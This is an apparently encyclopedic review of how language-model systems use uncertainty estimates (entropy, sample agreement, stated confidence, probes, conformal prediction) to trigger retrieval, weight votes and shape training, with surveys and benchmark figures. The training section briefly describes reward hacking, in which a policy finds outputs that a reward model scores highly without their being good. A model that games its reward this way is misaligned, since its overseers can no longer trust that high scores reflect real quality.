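# Uncertainty estimates as control signals in language-model reasoning, agents and reward models

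## Uncertainty estimates and what it means to act on them

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. A false answer can read as fluently as a true one, so researchers have developed uncertainty signals, which are numbers or sets, computed from a model or its outputs, that estimate how likely an output is to be wrong. For a long time these signals served mainly to warn readers. Language-model systems now also act on them, for instance by searching the web, running a longer chain of reasoning, asking the user a question or ignoring a training example. A control mechanism is the rule or training objective that turns a signal into a change in behaviour.

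*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) describes an early, simple system that acts on uncertainty estimates. It first answers a question from the model's own memory and returns that answer if its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, it searches Wikipedia or Google and answers again. If the new answer is still too uncertain, the system can ask a person. One of the uncertainty measures Han et al. tried is disagreement between answers. The model gives a main answer, then generates nine more with some randomness, and the uncertainty is the share of the nine that differ from the main one. If three differ, the uncertainty is one third. The designer must choose both an uncertainty measure and a threshold, and either choice can be wrong even if the other is right.

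### The signals

The cheapest signal is a by-product of writing the answer. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens *v*:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

With logarithms to base 2, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.08 bits. For a whole answer of *n* tokens, the usual summary is the length-normalized log-probability, the average over the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ given the prompt *x*:

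$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The division by *n* matters because every extra token lowers the joint probability, even when the model is confident in each one. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses exp(ℓ̄) as the confidence, which gives 0.9 in this example.

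The "entropy" that Han and colleagues used for longer answers can be misleading. They rescaled the probabilities of the answer's tokens to sum to one, then took the entropy of the rescaled values. A four-token answer in which every token had a probability near 1 gets close to the highest value possible for four tokens, so the measure partly tracks answer length.

Agreement among samples, the nine-answer check above, needs no probabilities at all. It works well when answers are short and easy to match. Free text is harder, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are different strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers imply each other, and then computing entropy over the groups. Suppose ten samples are ten different strings, eight of which mean Canberra and two Sydney. Entropy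 over the strings is 3.3 bits, and over the meanings 0.7. (The original method weights each group by the model's probabilities for its members; a simpler one just counts them.)

A system can also get an uncertainty estimate by prompting a model for one. Stated confidence is a number the model writes next to its answer, such as "80%". In a variant, a second model reads the hedging in the answer ("probably", "might") and turns it into a number. In another, P(True), the system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true". A written number comes from the same training as the rest of the model's prose. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's grounds for its answer.

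Stated confidence has become more competitive with token probability in reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The trace has often determined the answer by the time the model reaches the answer token, so that token's probability reflects little of the earlier doubt. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared the two signals in seven tests on reasoning models, and stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in four.

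A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that takes a model's internal activations as input and learns from labelled examples to predict correctness or some related outcome. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe was better than the model's stated confidence at predicting how the model would later judge its own answer. Probes can be only slightly better than output probabilities. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a separate model to judge the answers of a closed one. A probe on the judge's activations scored 0.878, against 0.859 for the judge's output probabilities, on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance.

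Ensembles compare the predictions of several models trained on the same task. Where the models give different probabilities, the training data did not determine the answer. Full copies of a large model require a lot of compute, so researchers usually train several small add-on modules for one shared model.

| Signal | Access | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, entropy | Token probabilities, which many commercial services hide | Almost none |
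| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text; token probabilities for the weighted form | Several more answers, plus a model to compare meanings |
| Stated confidence | Text only; token probabilities for P(True) | A few tokens or one more call |
| Probe | Internal activations and labelled answers | Training once, then almost none |
| Ensemble disagreement | Weights, to train several versions | Training, then one run per version |

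### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence estimate can be good in two largely independent ways. It is well calibrated if confidence matches observed accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact values.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Signal A assigns 0.60 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on it can pick out the doubtful questions to send to a search engine. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also warns about constant confidence. Signal B assigns 0.95 to the 60 right answers and 0.85 to the 40 wrong ones. It is very overconfident, since its 0.85 answers are never right, but a threshold of 0.9 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones.

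Three measures recur in this literature:

- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half (A scores 0.5, B scores 1).
- Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size (A scores 0, B scores 0.37).
- The Brier score is the mean of (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (A scores 0.24, B scores 0.29, and lower is better).

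The Brier score mixes the two properties, and here it gives A, the useless signal, a better score than B. This is a good reason not to choose a control signal by Brier score alone. Remapping can't repair A, but with some labelled data it can repair B, by mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0.

Real models show the same split. Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, correctly answered 91.5% of the questions that Tao and colleagues scored, and its stated confidence had a low ECE of 0.075. But that confidence was only a little better than chance at picking out the errors, with an AUROC of 0.578.

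### How well the estimators do

Tao and colleagues ran the widest comparison by number of models, testing 80 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. On average, confidence read from hedging language beat both numerically stated confidence and token probability by roughly 10% in AUROC and ECE. Some of that lead is an artefact, because the judging model marked malformed answers as uncertain and these tended to be wrong. This is why hedging had an AUROC of 0.763 on the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, higher than on the fifty-times-larger Qwen3-32B. Tao and colleagues also dropped an average of 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence from them.

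For the Qwen3 family the same study added agreement among ten samples, and on the largest of these models that signal was clearly ahead:

| Signal on Qwen3-32B | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.688 | 0.149 |
| Stated number | 0.689 | 0.228 |
| Hedging language | 0.705 | 0.218 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.817 | 0.082 |

Sampling more answers does not always give a better uncertainty estimate, though. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 estimators on five models, four of them with 4 billion parameters or fewer. The two methods that ranked best overall, Deg and EigV, sample several answers, link those with similar meanings, and measure how densely the answers are connected. But on trivia questions with Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity, which is the length-normalized log-probability in another form, reached an AUROC of 0.710 from a single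 answer, compared with 0.699 for semantic entropy, which uses several. On grade-school mathematics, where the same model had to answer without written working and was rarely right, 14 of 16 estimators scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

Wang and Zhang compared 24 estimators that need only text, on four models and four dataset settings, and none was best in every setting. Methods that combine several signals did well under most conditions. For models that also take images, the estimator seems to matter more than the model. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across estimators, but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across twelve models. A single fixed threshold transferred better to stronger models.

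Most of these results come from small or older models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Brier scores also depend on accuracy, so they don't measure calibration alone. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and a constant confidence of 0.827 would have scored about 0.143. Its better score of 0.103 means that its stated confidence carried information about which answers were wrong.

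### Two kinds of uncertainty

A single number also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself, such as a request with several valid readings. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that the two call for different actions, such as looking up a missing fact or asking the user about a vague request.

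An ensemble lets us separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty exactly. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions (the aleatoric part) plus a term for how much the members disagree (the epistemic part). Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question. If both give yes a probability of 50%, the average is 50% and the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives yes 100% and the other 0%, the average and the total are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

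A deployed language model is usually a single model, with no other ensemble members to disagree with, so the formula classifies all its uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Practical methods use substitutes, such as asking the model to answer under several readings of the question. Estimators also perform worse when several sources of uncertainty are mixed. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the best of 16 estimators on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.872 when the test questions involved one source of uncertainty, and 0.788 when they combined three.

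### From a score to a decision

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) precisely states the basic rule for acting on a confidence, which goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and *c* for abstaining, where *c* is between 0 and 0.5. If the most probable answer has probability *p*, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − *p*. The system should therefore abstain when *p* is at or below 1 − *c* and answer otherwise. With *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The system would answer whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, so the estimate of *p* has to be accurate near the threshold but can be rough elsewhere.

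A model should answer when *p*, its probability of being right, exceeds a threshold that depends only on the consequences of a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. A medical service and a quiz game can therefore run the same model but should abstain at different confidence levels. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) turns this into an exam rule: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a mistake loses three points. Training with one fixed penalty teaches the model a single level of risk tolerance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states.

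Many working systems set their thresholds some other way. For longer answers, Han and colleagues collected questions that the model had answered correctly and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of their uncertainties. This threshold lets through about nine in ten correct answers, but it doesn't limit how many wrong ones also pass or account for how serious each kind of error is.

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. The developer picks an error rate, say 10%, and takes a calibration set of questions with known answers. Each correct answer gets a score that is higher the worse it fits the model's predictions. With 99 calibration questions, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer that scores no higher than the cut-off, and this set will contain the right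 answer at least 90% of the time. A large set signals uncertainty. The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one, and it assumes that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. This assumption fails when the kind of question changes. It also fails for an agent's successive steps, because each step depends on the ones before.

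### Reporting a score and acting on it

A score reported after the fact can be judged by itself, but when a score decides what a system does next, its consequences matter too. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, calls these two uses monitoring and control, and gives the example of an agent that answers whenever its confidence is at least 0.7. The agent will answer when it reports 0.75, but if answers at that confidence are right only half the time, the threshold allows less reliable answers than its designer intended.

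Chhikara isolated the effect of recalibrating confidence scores by recording three models' answers and stated confidence after zero, one, two and three batches of evidence, then applying the same rule to these records with raw and with recalibrated confidence. Under the rule, a model answers if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieves more evidence, up to three times, before giving up or handing the question over. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, recalibration raised the share of all questions answered correctly by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the harder MuSiQue, it lowered that share for every model. Mistral Small 4's accuracy on the MuSiQue questions it answered rose from 15.9% to 45.5%, but it answered only 7.3% of the questions instead of nearly all of them, so correct answers fell from 15.9% of the total to 3.3%. It also made almost three retrievals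 per question. Retrieving all the evidence every time and then always answering would have produced correct answers to 54.9% of the questions.

Part of the problem was that Chhikara had fitted the recalibration to answers given without evidence, and by the third retrieval the recalibrated scores were less accurate than the raw ones. A more general problem is that even a perfect estimate of whether the current answer is right does not show whether another search would improve it. Chow's rule avoids this problem because abstaining has a fixed, known penalty, whereas searching uses resources and has an uncertain benefit.

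### Acting on uncertainty during training

Uncertainty can also steer what a model learns. Much of the training in question is reinforcement learning from a reward model. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer, and a reward model *r* learns to give the preferred output the higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which in this role is the policy π, so that its outputs score higher. The reward model is only reliable on outputs similar to those it learned from, and a policy under enough pressure will find outputs that score well without being good. This is reward hacking. The standard brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀, so that training maximizes, for prompts *x* and outputs *y*,

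$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. The penalty depends only on distance from that model, not on whether the reward model's score for a particular output is well founded. An uncertainty signal could supply that information.

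## How surveys sort the methods by signal and mechanism

An agent can use uncertainty estimates to run a web search when its answer looks doubtful, and a training run can use them to discount doubtful rewards. These uses belong to different research literatures, but *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys both. The survey came out in January 2026 and appeared that July in the Findings of ACL, a companion volume to a large computational-linguistics conference.

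They argue that uncertainty is moving from what Chhikara called monitoring to control. They call a score a passive metric if the system computes it after finishing an output, to show whether the output is reliable, and an active signal if it changes what the system does next.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why a score at the end is not enough. An early mistake in a long chain of reasoning can spoil every later step, and the final score comes too late to go back. An agent has to choose between its own memory, a tool and a person before it answers. A system's uncertainty also changes as it branches or interacts with its surroundings. They describe the active signal as working in real time, though a good part of the survey is about training.

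According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier surveys mostly sort methods by whether they measure uncertainty from token probabilities, consistency among samples, or groups of answers with the same meaning. Others start from statistical theory, calibration or the sources of uncertainty. A survey sorted by measurement would group a hallucination detector with an agent that decides when to search if both compare sampled answers. Zhang and colleagues instead group that agent with other agents that decide when to use tools, whatever signal they use.

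### Signal and mechanism

The survey has three domains, each with three main subdivisions:

- In reasoning, methods choose among several attempts at a problem, guide a single attempt, or decide how much computation a problem deserves.
- In agents, methods respond to the agent's own doubt, decide when to call a tool, or track how uncertainty builds up over many steps.
- In reinforcement learning, methods make reward models harder to exploit, turn a model's own confidence into a reward, or divide reasoning into steps so that each step can get its own feedback.

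For each domain, a table lists methods with one column for the uncertainty signal ("the what") and one for the control mechanism ("the how"). Together the tables have 32 rows, 16 of them on reasoning. Seven of the rows, lightly reworded, give an idea of the range:

| Domain | Method | Signal | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | CISC | Length-normalized probability | Confidence-weighted voting |
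| Reasoning | UnCert-CoT | Entropy, or the gap between the top probabilities | Threshold that switches on step-by-step reasoning |
| Agents | SMARTAgent | Internal uncertainty score | Policy learned by fine-tuning |
| Agents | SAUP | Entropy at each step | Carrying the scores forward and combining them |
| Reinforcement learning | URM | Variance of the predicted reward | Penalty in the training objective |
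| Reinforcement learning | Entropy minimization | Entropy of the final prediction | Training objective that needs no labels |
| Reinforcement learning | EDU-PRM | High token entropy | Automatic division of reasoning into steps |

Four of these rows list entropy as a signal, and each method uses it differently. One uses it to trigger longer reasoning, another adds it to a running total of risk, a third trains the model to reduce it, and a fourth uses it to mark where one step ends and the next begins. The mechanism column also separates rules written by a designer, such as a threshold, from behaviour learned by a model. The entries range in precision from "length-normalized probability", which is a formula, to the vague "reinforcement signals".

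Zhang and colleagues order some of their subdivisions from simple to advanced. The simplest agents decline when they are unsure. More advanced agents identify the source of their uncertainty, and the most advanced ask the question that would reduce it the most. For tool use, the progression runs from thresholds applied at run time to models trained to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The later stages are also more demanding, because questions burden the user and training requires a specialized dataset.

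No common test supports these orderings. The survey includes no large-scale comparative experiments and describes its main contribution as a conceptual framework and a synthesis of existing work. It leaves the details of uncertainty estimation and calibration to other surveys.

An appendix rates many of the methods for computational cost and difficulty of implementation, and describes these ratings as "subjective and context-dependent". It justifies each rating by how the method works. CISC, for example, is rated high for computational cost because it samples several complete attempts, and low for difficulty because it then only scores them and counts votes. The cost ratings don't all cover the same parts of a method. SMARTAgent's low rating covers running the finished agent but not building its training data. Training on a model's own confidence is also rated low because the reward takes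 almost no compute, but the reinforcement learning around it takes more. The ratings therefore help show where a method's computational costs fall, but they can't be used to rank methods against each other.

The same appendix recommends methods for particular situations, on the same basis as the ratings. For hard mathematics where accuracy matters more than speed, it suggests voting weighted by confidence in the critical steps. For chatbots and code generation, where difficulty varies, it suggests using extra computation only when uncertainty is high.

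Zhang and colleagues also criticize the field's benchmarks for mostly testing whether an estimate is accurate. They want benchmarks that measure how much a system gains by acting on the estimate. Chhikara's replay experiment, which applied the same retrieval rule to raw and recalibrated confidence, is a small test of this kind.

### Source, method and stage

In a survey dated August 2026, Lin and colleagues object that earlier surveys of uncertainty in agents neither sort estimation methods by the stage of the agent's work nor start from a documented set of papers. They list the survey by Zhang and colleagues under "positions and perspectives".

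Their own search of five databases, up to 9 July 2026, returned 2,405 records. After screening, two annotators independently labelled 717 works as core, background or irrelevant. The 717 included 143 decoys from unrelated fields, which the team had added as a check. The annotators agreed on 75% of the works. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a moderate 0.565, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the annotators disagreed, a language model proposed one of their two labels and a third person decided, accepting the proposal 80% of the time. This left 120 core papers.

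Two people then classified each core paper independently on three axes and settled their differences by discussion. The kappa of 0.565 measures agreement on which papers to include, so it isn't evidence that the classification is reliable.

| Axis | Question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Source | What is the uncertainty? | Aleatoric; epistemic; tools and environment; accumulated over steps; passed between agents |
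| Method family | How does the method estimate or use it? | Stated confidence; sampling and consistency; token probability; conformal prediction; Bayesian methods and ensembles; propagation along a trajectory; abstention and deferral; uncertainty-aware training; other |
| Pipeline stage | Where does the method operate? | Planning; tool use; retrieval; memory; multi-step reasoning; coordination of several agents |

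The three sources beyond the classical pair are listed separately because each calls for a different response. If a tool is unreliable, the agent can repeat the query or check another source. If an early error has spread, the agent may have to go back several steps. If several agents agree only because they share a flaw, the system needs to weigh their claims or preserve a dissenting view.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. An unreliable tool is a source of epistemic uncertainty if the agent doesn't know how reliable it is, and of aleatoric uncertainty if the tool is simply noisy. The method axis also mixes ways of estimating uncertainty, such as token probability, with ways of using it, such as abstention and training. They considered but rejected a separate axis for responses to uncertainty, because it would have held only two families and left most papers without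 a label. They also found estimation and response hard to separate in practice. A conformal abstention rule, for instance, both estimates uncertainty and decides whether to abstain.

This is the main difference from Zhang and colleagues, whose tables give every method a mechanism. Under the three-axis scheme, a method that samples several answers and searches when they disagree could get the tags "sampling" and "retrieval", but no tag for the disagreement threshold that triggers the search. The scheme does show where in an agent's work a method applies, which the signal and mechanism columns don't.

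A table of pipeline stages against method families shows where the papers cluster. The largest group, with 18 papers, applies sampling and consistency methods to retrieval. Lin and colleagues suggest that resampling carries over easily from ordinary question answering to retrieval, where tasks are short and correct answers are often available. The next largest group, with 15 papers, applies propagation methods to multi-step reasoning, where errors can build up over many steps.

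These cells count tags, and a paper can have several on each axis. The 120 papers have 206 stage tags and 210 family tags. A paper tagged "retrieval" and "memory" as well as "sampling" and "abstention" adds one to each of four cells, even if it only resamples answers during retrieval. The 18 and the 15 may therefore include some of the same papers, and adding them up doesn't give a share of the literature. Memory is the clearest case of inflation because 31 papers have that tag, but only 4 have it as their sole stage and 20 are also about retrieval. Some papers are missing from an axis, including 32 with no source tag.

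Calibration has no cell of its own, although 59 papers report it. Lin and colleagues treat it as a property rather than a family of methods, since researchers can measure or improve the calibration of any estimator. A calibration cell would have been the largest, but grouping the papers this way would not show how any of the methods work.

Empty or nearly empty cells need similar care. The search terms came from the same axes as the classification, so the survey could have missed work that uses other vocabulary. Lin and colleagues checked three sparse combinations with searches worded independently of the category labels. In a search for probes of a model's internal activations that evaluate an agent's actions, they found seven related works, including one that uses such probes to stop an agent early when it is likely to fail. They concluded that sparse cells are under-covered rather than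 empty. In another check, their survey covered 79 of 83 eligible papers cited by two earlier works on agent uncertainty, one by Oh and colleagues and the other by Kirchhof and colleagues.

### Surveys with other starting points

Neither of those two works sets out to catalogue methods. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, ask what the uncertainty of an agent's whole run consists of. Take an agent that books flights. It starts with a task specification *E*₀ and a first request *O*₀ from the user. At each turn *i* it takes an action *A*ᵢ, such as asking a question or querying a database, and receives an observation *O*ᵢ, such as the user's reply. The environment state *E*ᵢ holds the record of the conversation and the contents of the database. If *U* is entropy, the uncertainty of a run with *T* turns is

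$$U(E_0,O_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[U(A_i\mid E_{i-1},O_{i-1})+U(O_i\mid A_i,E_i)\Big]$$

Existing lines of research are then special cases that keep only some of the terms. Most work on single answers keeps one action term, the uncertainty of the answer given the question, and ignores ambiguity in the question. Work on multi-step reasoning keeps a series of action terms and sums them, averages them or takes the largest. Neither includes the observations from users and tools.

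The formula also helps explain the four challenges around which Oh and colleagues organize the rest of their paper. The first is to choose an estimator for *U*. They compare three families by the access they need, how much computation they use and their theoretical basis, and each has a weakness that worsens in long tasks. The second is to estimate the observation terms, since the agent doesn't know how probable a user's reply was. The third is to model how uncertainty falls when the agent gathers information, as well as how it spreads. The last is a shortage of detailed test data, since only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks they examined evaluate every turn.

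The formulation assumes one agent working through one task. Oh and colleagues warn that it may not suit settings where observations are unreliable or adversarial, or where the environment changes at random. An agent would especially need a good uncertainty estimate in those settings.

In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) question the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which many of these schemes rely on. They set out seven schools of thought and show that some contradict each other even in simple cases. In the earlier example of two models, one is certain of yes and the other is certain of no. If the evidence has ruled out all other models, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement, as in the ensemble formula, but close to its minimum when defined as the number of plausible models remaining, because only two are left. Under a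 third definition, it depends on how much training data lies near the question.

Estimates of the two kinds can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments across many methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. The ensemble formula splits uncertainty exactly into two terms, but this helps little if both terms rank the questions in nearly the same order.

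For a chatbot, the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also moves during the conversation. The chatbot can reduce uncertainty that looks irreducible, such as that from a vague request, by asking what the user meant. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore propose research on each phase of an interaction: what the user has left unspecified, which questions would fill the gap, and how to express the uncertainty that remains. They want the chatbot to express it in words, describing the competing possibilities and what would decide between them. If the recipient is another automated system, they prefer a number because a threshold is easier to apply to it. They also accept that the old terms remain useful in training, such as for choosing which examples to label.

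Lin and colleagues keep both classical categories but concede that the boundary between them is unclear for agents. They also describe two works from 2026. Xia and colleagues survey how uncertainty spreads through an agent system. Papamarkou and colleagues argue that every component should report a probability distribution and that the system should combine these distributions consistently. No agent system among the 120 papers does this.

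Surveys of reinforcement learning also cover uncertainty as a training signal, but they classify it differently. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort rewards by their source and the outside evidence that supports them. A model's certainty and the agreement among its samples are one source. Others include learned judges, reference answers and observable results, such as whether a program runs. Zhang and colleagues group confidence rewards with uncertainty-aware reward models because both use uncertainty. Yang and colleagues instead put them with program execution, since either can replace a person's judgment of each new output.

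Yang and colleagues sort these methods into five levels by how much work people still do during training. At L0 people judge individual outputs, and at L1 their judgments are built into a reusable evaluator. Confidence rewards belong at L2, where the reward no longer depends on human evaluation of each output. At L3 the system also generates its own tasks and environments, and at L4, an idealized end point, tasks, rewards and model develop together. Yang and colleagues note that a higher level doesn't mean a more capable or reliable system, and they warn that rewards become more vulnerable to miscalibration, shared errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence. A confidence reward is especially vulnerable because the model being trained also produces the evidence for its score.

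## Weighting votes among several reasoning attempts

A system can use agreement among samples to choose an answer as well as to measure uncertainty. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, in which a model works through the same question several times with some randomness and the system returns the most common final answer. The attempts are independent, unlike those of agents that read each other's messages. Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. For example, if a model is right only 20% of the time but its wrong answers all differ, the correct answer still wins the vote.

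The drawback is the amount of text the model has to generate. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, took 511 extra reasoning traces per question, for a total of 100 million extra tokens.

A plain vote counts a hesitant trace as much as a confident one. A weighted vote gives each trace *i* a weight *w*ᵢ based on its confidence and picks the answer with the highest total:

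$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} w_i$$

Suppose three traces give answer A with confidence 0.3 each, and two give B with confidence 0.8 each. A wins the plain vote by three to two, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.9. Weighting corrects a mistake if B is right and causes one if A is right. It could cause one if two traces misread the question in the same way and then calculate smoothly, while the three correct traces have lower confidence because they stop to check their work.

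The outcome also depends on the size of the difference in confidence. With confidences of 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B, A would still win by 2.7 to 1.9.

### Rescaling the confidence

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, make small differences count by rescaling them. Their method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), turns the confidences *c*₁ to *c*ₘ of *m* traces into weights that sum to one:

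$$w_i=\frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(c_j/T)}$$

The temperature *T* controls how much confidence counts relative to the number of votes. A very high *T* gives a plain vote, and a very low one gives nearly all the weight to the most confident trace. In the example with 0.90 and 0.95, A gets 59% of the weight at *T* = 1, but B gets 52% at *T* = 0.1 and 99% at *T* = 0.01.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tried four confidence signals: the length-normalized probability of the whole response, a written 0 or 1, a written score from 0 to 100, and P(True). The last three need a prompt of about 20 tokens after each trace, which is little compared with the hundreds of tokens in the trace. They tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and the harder MATH), MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning puzzles. They chose *T* separately for each model and signal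 using a held-out tenth of the questions, so the method needs some labelled answers.

P(True) worked best. With it, ten traces were as accurate as 18.6 traces under plain voting, a 46% reduction, and five were as accurate as 8.4. When both methods used the same number of traces, it improved accuracy by 1.6% at five traces and 1.1% at ten. These are relative gains, so 1.1% would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.8%.

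A badly chosen temperature can make the weighted vote worse than the plain one. With written scores from 0 to 100 and *T* = 1, a five-point lead multiplies a trace's weight by 148, so one trace often decides the result. With ten traces, this weighting lowered accuracy by 1.4%. Always taking the answer with the highest P(True) lowered it by 4.5%.

### Telling right from wrong within one question

The signal with the best calibration was the least useful for voting. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with a measure they call within-question discrimination (WQD). It takes every pair of responses to the same question in which one is right and the other wrong, and gives the share of pairs in which the right one has the higher confidence. If *R*⁺ and *R*⁻ are the right and wrong responses to question *q*, then

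$$\mathrm{WQD}=\frac{\sum_q \#\{(r,r')\in R_q^+\times R_q^- : c(r)>c(r')\}}{\sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|}$$

| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | WQD | Traces saved by CISC at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Written 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The ECE values were measured after a rescaling that improves calibration. Unlike ECE, WQD ranks the four signals in the same order as the savings, though four signals is a small sample.

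A well-calibrated signal can fail to improve a vote because calibration compares confidence with accuracy across all questions. Suppose half the questions are easy for a model, which gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, and it gets 5% of them right. A signal that gives 0.95 to every answer on an easy question and 0.05 to every answer on a hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.95 over all answers. But it gives all the traces for a question the same weight, so the weighted vote has the same result as an unweighted one. A system could still use this signal to decide which questions to send to a search engine.

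P(True) seems to partly reflect the quality of the reasoning. Two doctoral students checked 90 responses for signs of poor reasoning without seeing the confidence scores. They found them in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence.

### Scoring the intermediate answers

CISC gives each trace one overall score. *CER* (Confidence Enhanced Reasoning; Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) instead scores the results that a trace reaches along the way. The prompt tells the model to work in steps that each end in an answer. CER scores the numbers for mathematics and the proper nouns for general-knowledge questions. It ignores the tokens in between, on the grounds that some uncertainty is natural while a thought is incomplete.

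The confidence of an intermediate answer is the product of its token probabilities. If a trace has *n* such answers with confidences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, its weight is

$$w=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} j\,c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} j}$$

Later steps count more toward the weight of an attempt's vote. For three steps with confidences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the weight is (0.9 + 1.2 + 2.7)/6 = 0.8. Using only the last answer's confidence worked clearly worse, but other ways of combining the steps, such as taking the minimum, gave similar results.

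Razghandi and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using ten traces per question and 500 questions from each of five datasets. Averaged over the three mathematics datasets, CER beat plain voting by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The largest gain on any one of these three was for OLMo 2 7B on MathQA, from 52.0% to 59.4%. Razghandi and colleagues first reported 18.0% for Mistral 7B with CER on MATH, below plain voting's 20.4%, but changed it to 24.0% in a later version of the paper.

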